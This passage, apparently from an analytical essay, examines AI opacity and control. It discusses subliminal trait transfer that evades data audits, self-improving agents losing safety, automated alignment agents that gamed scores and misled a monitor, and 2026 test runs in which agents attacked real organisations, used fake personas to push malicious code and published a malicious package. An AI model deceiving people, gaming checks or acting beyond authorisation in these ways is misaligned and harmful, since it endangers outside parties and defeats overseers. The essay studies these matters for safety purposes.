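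The 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the rate for a real system. The chances may not be independent, because a system with a corrupted target might make further corruption more likely or help to hide it. But a later check might find an old error, which people could then undo if they had kept earlier versions. Experiments give a better idea of what the corruption might look like.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

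One kind of corruption could get past anyone who checks a successor's training data by reading it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models as follows:

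1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. They trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists.
5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one test, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers.

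The likely explanation is that the teacher's preference for wolves shifts its activations, which slightly changes which digits it outputs. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those digits by learning a similar shift, and so acquires the preference too. This would explain why the two models need to share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that the effect does not appear when their base models differ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says more cautiously that the effect is most consistent when they share one.

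A self-improving system could easily meet this condition, because it might train its successor on its own output, starting from its own weights. If the original system had acquired a bad trait, a reviewer could read every line of the training data and find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that standard audits of training data can miss such traits. The effect is not specific to harmful traits, so it could also help preserve good ones, but it is too fragile for developers to rely on.

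Nief and colleagues show how fragile the effect is. They trained most of their students with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights contains a million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 learns two narrower tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds their product to the original. Together, the two tables contain 16,000 numbers. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. The student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared.

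The effect also depended on the wording around the question. During training, each list of numbers had followed a standard instruction telling the student that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. Without that instruction, the student that had mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way of passing on behaviour. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not give details of that service's training method.

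An unstable effect can be a serious problem for anyone checking a system. Users who kept the standard instruction would have heard about wolves half the time, but a reviewer who left it out would have seen almost nothing unusual in the student. The reviewer also has to guess what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that when a teacher has a favourite colour, the student's preference for a related colour can grow more than its preference for the teacher's own, which a test for the teacher's colour alone would miss.

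Researchers have since found more ways for traits to pass between models, and some ways to detect them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the finding from language to other kinds of data. It also describes how to identify a trait from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, the researchers produced the trait in some teachers by altering their activations. The direction in which the resulting data moved the student's weights gave some indication of that alteration. People may therefore be able to detect a trait from changes in a model's weights even when they cannot see it in the training data, at least if they know roughly how the trait arose.

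Prevention is harder. One defence uses several datasets for the same task and generates answers by consensus, which keeps a trait found in only a few of the datasets out of the answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this does not stop a model from learning the trait.

### Drift in agents that improve themselves

Cloud and colleagues planted the traits they studied. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended harmful changes in agents that were only trying to get better at their work. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

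In the memory test, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organise another coding agent's work. The researchers also tried simple remedies, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references only and the second to consider safety when choosing between answers.

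| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Both parts that changed were transparent. The memory consisted of written advice about programming, and the new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them. The workflow's final step tended to prefer more detailed attempts, which were often more dangerous when the request was harmful. Despite the transparency of both parts, this effect was hard to foresee, partly because it depended on how an opaque language model would respond.

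Readable records did help explain what had gone wrong. In another experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and learned from their ratings, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but much worse at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that it had granted an unreasonable refund between those two tests and received a high rating. It had apparently learned that refunds lead to good ratings. The shop could find and delete such an entry, which would be much harder if the agent had stored the lesson in its weights.

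When the model itself changed, the decline was gradual. Shao and colleagues tested a model every ten steps as it trained itself on problems it had generated, and found that it became less safe over 200 steps, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A check that compared each version only with the one before it might not reject any version. Yudkowsky had suggested keeping copies of the original AI, with its original goals, to watch for problems in later generations. Comparing each new version with the first one would at least reveal a slow decline.

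Extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from one of these self-trained models only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The remedies in the table also left the agents less safe than they were at the start. But these were low-effort first attempts, and tests with harmful requests measure only a small part of friendliness.

Like the AIs in Yudkowsky's chess tournament, the agents were improved by a process that rewarded success at tasks and never tested whether they still refused harmful requests. The results are good evidence that safe behaviour can weaken when nobody protects it. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if every version had to pass a safety test before replacing the last one. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedure still concentrate on gains in ability, and few also measure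 whether the system continued to respect its constraints.

### Automated alignment research

If AI systems change too quickly for people to keep correcting them, other AI systems might do it instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten common failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, revealing private information and giving in to tricks meant to get harmful answers.

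Five agents worked on each failure at the same time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and propose a training method, and after a monitor had approved its code, it could train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the room for improvement the method had used:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

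A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents' final score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the best method improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and usually reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, which supports Yudkowsky's view that training needs to cover a variety of situations.

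Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents did better on all seven, passing the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed.

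The experiment that comes closest to recursive self-improvement used one model to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

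These results are evidence that builders can improve a network's behaviour without understanding it. The agents mostly changed the training and checked the scores. To make models resist harmful requests, however, some agents edited an internal direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal, so a little interpretability was useful.

But the study deals mainly with instilling behaviour and checking it shortly afterwards. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They chose failures that people already know how to measure, and acknowledge that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark for the agents to work on. They also expect serious failures that appear only after days of work to take much longer to study, so progress on alignment could fall behind progress on ability.

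A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had copied a benchmark's format into its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt that the monitor had found, but nobody knows how many it missed. Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, reviewed the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so these checks may well have shared a blind spot. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones could tamper with the scoring.

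### Whether clear goals are enough, or even necessary

Even if Yudkowsky had got the readable goals he wanted, they might have been the wrong goals. He illustrated this with an imaginary programmer who tells an AI to love its mother and father, meaning its makers. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he objects, the AI concludes that its real goal must be to satisfy him, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. Both times, the goal is clear but wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that a friendly AI must be able to recognise and correct mistakes in the goals people give it.

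Readable code does not prevent a system from corrupting a good goal either. Yudkowsky quotes a 1983 account of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and scored each one for usefulness. One rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score, and at first Lenat and his colleagues could not understand why. By watching it closely, they found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. They solved the problem by protecting a small part of the code from modification.

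Opacity can come with an advantage. A conventional program would need an exact definition of a fair refund, and its programmer would probably forget some cases. A language model can apply an instruction such as "treat customers fairly" to a case nobody anticipated, because it has learned how people use those words. Yudkowsky listed this ability among the requirements for friendly AI, since no programmer can describe every situation in advance. A shop that replaces a rule-based program with a language model therefore makes its system more opaque but its instructions easier to write. The model may still act unfairly even if it can identify what is fair. But Barrat's "every step" is too strong, because a step toward opacity can make the first two tasks easier while making the other two harder.

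Whether people need to understand a system's goals depends on how else they can preserve and check its behaviour. A shop does not need to understand its refund agent if it limits the size of refunds, regularly checks a sample of them and keeps an old version of the agent to go back to. Nobody can yet build a provably stable agent to use instead, even with readable code, partly because of the Löbian obstacle. Tests and limits are much less reassuring for a system that can do irreversible damage and might behave well only while people are testing it.

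Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI whose goals had gone wrong to pretend to be friendly until it was too powerful to stop. He proposed running the AI on deterministic hardware with a "flight recorder" that would store every input and its exact timing, so that engineers could reconstruct the AI's complete state at any past moment. People could then search indefinitely for the moment when the AI first decided to hide its intentions. To stay hidden, it would have to fool inspection tools invented later as well as existing ones.

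He admitted that this would take an enormous amount of computing. Checking the AI's whole history would take as much as the AI had used in its lifetime. A less demanding version would store readable summaries of the AI's thoughts where it could not alter them. Developers do something similar when they save a model's written reasoning. This version works only if the intention to hide something appears in the summaries before the AI has found a way to leave it out.

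Either record could let people understand a system later, even if they could not understand it while it was running. That would be soon enough for the refund agent, since the shop can recover from a few bad refunds. It would be too late if the system had done something irreversible in the meantime.

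## Whether people keep control of systems they do not understand

A record that explains a system's conduct months later can prevent further harm only if people can still stop the system. Barrat conceded that they usually can, since scientists do not routinely lose control of black-box systems. Control means that authorised people can inspect, redirect, stop and correct a system. Two pioneers of computing disagreed in 1960 about whether people would keep these abilities once machines could learn.

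### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed to programs that played checkers. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight. A learning program also stops from time to time to adjust the weights to fit the games it has won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours, it could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

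Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine eventually. But he worried that they might do so long after the machine had finished its task, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it.

He added that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory can switch it off on any day he likes. He may still go bankrupt if he learns only now that he should have stopped six months ago. The size of his loss depends on two delays:

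unsold bottles = daily output × (days to notice + days to stop)

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, and the owner takes 180 days to notice the problem and another day to stop the machines. By then it has made 1.81 million bottles. An instant off switch would have prevented only 10,000 of those. A stock count every 30 days would have prevented at least 1.5 million, and the owner could have done it without knowing how the machines worked. So Wiener's example supports the need for timely information about what a machine is doing, but not the need to understand its mechanism.

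Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in Science four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (reproduced on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine has only the intentions its programmer specified and subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He still held this view two decades later, when, in draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fear of automation as almost paranoid and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

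Samuel was right that we can explain what a machine does without supposing it has a will of its own, but Wiener's fears did not depend on it having one. Wiener retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The man made the wish himself, but he would never have agreed to getting the money that way.

Their real disagreement is about Samuel's subsidiary intentions. A language-model agent also derives intermediate steps from a task that somebody set, but it does so using weights adjusted by training rather than rules specified by a programmer. Samuel can therefore be right about where such an agent's final goal comes from but wrong about the steps.

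### The case for control without understanding

People can control a system through its behaviour even if they can't explain its inner workings. They can test it, limit what it is allowed to do, release it to a few users first, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

Wood and Rebera illustrate the value of limiting an opaque system's authority with the example of one that identifies threats for a security service. The system flags an unarmed man for reasons nobody could have predicted. A guard looks at the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and takes no further action. If the system could fire a weapon by itself, the same error might kill the man. On this view, opacity threatens control mainly when the system can also act on its own.

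The guard protects the man only if she has the time and the will to overrule the machine. Wood and Rebera point out that no person is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and that people tend to defer to automated advice. They also treat judgement as a finite resource. A guard who has to check 2,000 alerts in a shift may approve them by habit, much as busy reviewers may approve code without comment.

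OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example of staged release. While a limited group inside the company was using a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. IT Brief describes one case in which the model found many stuck processes and issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop in that part of the system. The command timed out before it could run. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

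OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that same day the company shut down a service used for training because it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Staged release protects the public from faults that the developer finds during internal use, but it does not protect anyone from what an agent does during that use if the agent can reach the outside world.

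Rolling back a system has a similar limit. Engineers can restore last week's version of an agent in minutes, but they cannot recall a message it has sent or make a password it has published secret again.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, add that developers can read and alter every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. This access is an advantage because training can use it to reduce measured error without anyone having to understand the weights. But if no test reveals that a model tends to deceive its users, training has no error to reduce, and an engineer who can change any of billions of weights still doesn't know which to change. Changing the weights also corrects only the next run, so an agent that is already doing harm continues until somebody notices.

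Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), rely on ordinary safety engineering and institutions to keep AI under control. Engineers can give a program only the access it needs, keep backups and install an independent cut-out, and inspectors and courts can penalise those who don't. Such methods have made many dangerous technologies tolerably safe, although few users of those technologies could explain how they work. But engineers developed many of these methods by studying accidents, which works only if people survive the accidents and can safely wait for the lessons.

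Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people could not keep control of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He regards restricted environments and off switches as temporary measures at best. He also thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases, and writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where the survival of humanity is at stake.

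Yampolskiy studies the worst case because anyone who could solve it could also handle the easier ones. That is sound, but people who cannot control a superintelligence may still be able to control a refund agent, and Yampolskiy says that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. His argument is therefore compatible with Barrat's concession about existing systems, but it counts against extending that concession to every future system.

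### Test runs that reached the outside world

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, to measure the most the models could do.

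In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people, used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts when somebody challenged it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

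In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", a name Samuel would have disliked. AISI's explanation is still close to Samuel's. The agents took these actions to complete their assigned task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

Anthropic had already disclosed incidents of its own. After OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 earlier test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models entered or attacked real systems belonging to a total of three outside organisations.

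The three Claude models behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs and obtained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used what it had collected from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
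- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When its reasoning concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

### Opacity, misconfiguration or weak supervision

A correct internet setting is the change that would most clearly have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the test environment. Neither company noticed. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. It stopped the problem within a day of noticing it, but noticing took about three months, a delay that Wiener's factory owner also faced.

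Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion because a wrong setting is easier to fix than a model's tendencies. The evidence only partly supports it. Anthropic says the models that recognised a real system and kept going believed it was part of the exercise, but it describes such reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. A correct setting would have kept the model away from the company without changing what the model does when it knows a target is real.

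Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. Auditors usually worry that a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning shows the reverse problem, that a model which treats tests as unreal may do real damage when it mistakes the world for a test.

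AISI's case has more causes. AISI intended the internet access, but admits that it did not reconsider this practice quickly enough as models became more capable. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Errors in some of its instructions also led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went beyond the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the errors are not a full explanation. Scientific American's independent report, *AI agents went rogue again*, also points to gaps in monitoring and containment.

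Wiener's sum can be applied to the delays at AISI. The agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and AISI ended every run within an hour. Noticing the actions may therefore have taken up to three days. Live monitoring would have shortened that longer delay, and it would not have required anyone to understand the models.

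Opacity did contribute, because AISI did not anticipate how far the agents would go. If its staff could have seen this tendency in Mythos 5 beforehand, they would presumably have restricted the connection. Opacity also limits what they can learn from the incident, because they still can't say when the agent registered that its actions were real, or how far it treated them as fiction. The fix depends on the answer. Training the model to treat uncertain targets as real might correct a mistaken belief, but it would do little about a willingness to deceive people the model knows are real.

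In both cases, people could have prevented the harm with better settings and supervision, without understanding the networks any better. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, but two well-resourced organisations with security expertise did not apply it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, although the models had used only basic techniques.

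### Pausing and resuming

Control includes the ability to stop a system, and developers did this several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended the research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI says this work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

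OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two further steps. The company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic also halted training for a time, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database.

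In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The model's actions were reason enough to stop, whether or not anyone could explain them.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing those in its defences. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that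 affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

The pauses are the best evidence for Barrat's concession. People who could not explain their models stopped them, changed the conditions and started again. But each pause followed an incident or a discovery, and a weakness that hides an agent's actions from the monitors would delay the discovery. The pauses were also expensive and largely at the company's discretion, so a developer that feared losing its lead might not pause even if it could.

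### What "routinely" means

Barrat wrote that scientists do not "routinely" lose control. A count of incidents cannot show whether he is still right. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which would be an alarming number out of 1,000 runs and a small one out of a billion. The AISI and Anthropic figures can be turned into rates, because both organisations counted the runs in which nothing happened:

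| Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions or intrusions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 at AISI | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Five other models at AISI | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Claude models in Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |

AISI's overall share is 10 in 122, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's. The tests differed too much for that ratio to measure relative carelessness. AISI tested a single difficult exercise with the internet open and the filters off, while Anthropic's total covers a much wider range of runs. Anthropic's post does not give the number of runs with an open connection. If only 600 had one, the rate among those would be 1%.

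The AISI percentages are also uncertain. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind, so the 10 runs are not 10 independent events. The 44 clean runs also do not show that the other five models are safe. If those models misbehaved in 6.6% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs would still be about 5%.

None of these figures describes ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and developers normally leave their filters on. But people can count only the incidents they detect, and several of the detected incidents went unnoticed for days or months.

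An event that is rare per run can also happen many times a day if there are enough runs. At Anthropic's rate of about one in 23,500, a company that carried out a million similar runs a day would have about 43 intrusions. Whether that counts as routine loss of control depends on how long each intrusion lasts and whether people can undo it. If nobody could undo the harm, even one intrusion in a million runs would be too many.

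On this evidence, Barrat's concession still holds for ordinary use, as far as anyone has detected, but not for Mythos 5 under AISI's conditions, where about one run in five went beyond what people had authorised.

### Systems that redesign themselves

Barrat feared a system that could rewrite itself without help, and the systems reviewed here do not yet do that. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning in the company's research. When the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the cases. People also decided which model to train next and when to release it.

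AISI regained control by ending the runs, which was enough because the agents had not escaped from its test environment. If an agent had been choosing the data for its successor, ending the run would not have removed whatever it had already passed on, and people would also have had to find and reject the successor. Successful shutdowns like AISI's, however many there are, do not show how often people would fail to do that.

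There is some evidence that more capable models may be easier to control. Of the three Claude models, only the most recent stopped when it recognised that its target was real, although it had broken into a real company before it stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this comparison because the incidents were few and their circumstances differed.

The incidents can also be compared with Omohundro's prediction that an agent with almost any goal will try to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources. In the excerpt printed by The Daily Beast, he claims that even a chess-playing robot will try to break into other machines and copy itself unless people design it very carefully.

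The agents of 2026 broke into other machines to pursue assigned goals. Mythos 5 also tried and failed to get money for a phone number to use in its attack. But Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves out or deliberately escape, and neither Anthropic nor AISI reports any resistance to being switched off. The tests gave the agents little reason to resist, since a run that ended after the agent found the hidden data still succeeded. A system whose task was to keep improving itself would have more reason to resist, because stopping would interrupt that task, but these runs did not test what such a system would do.
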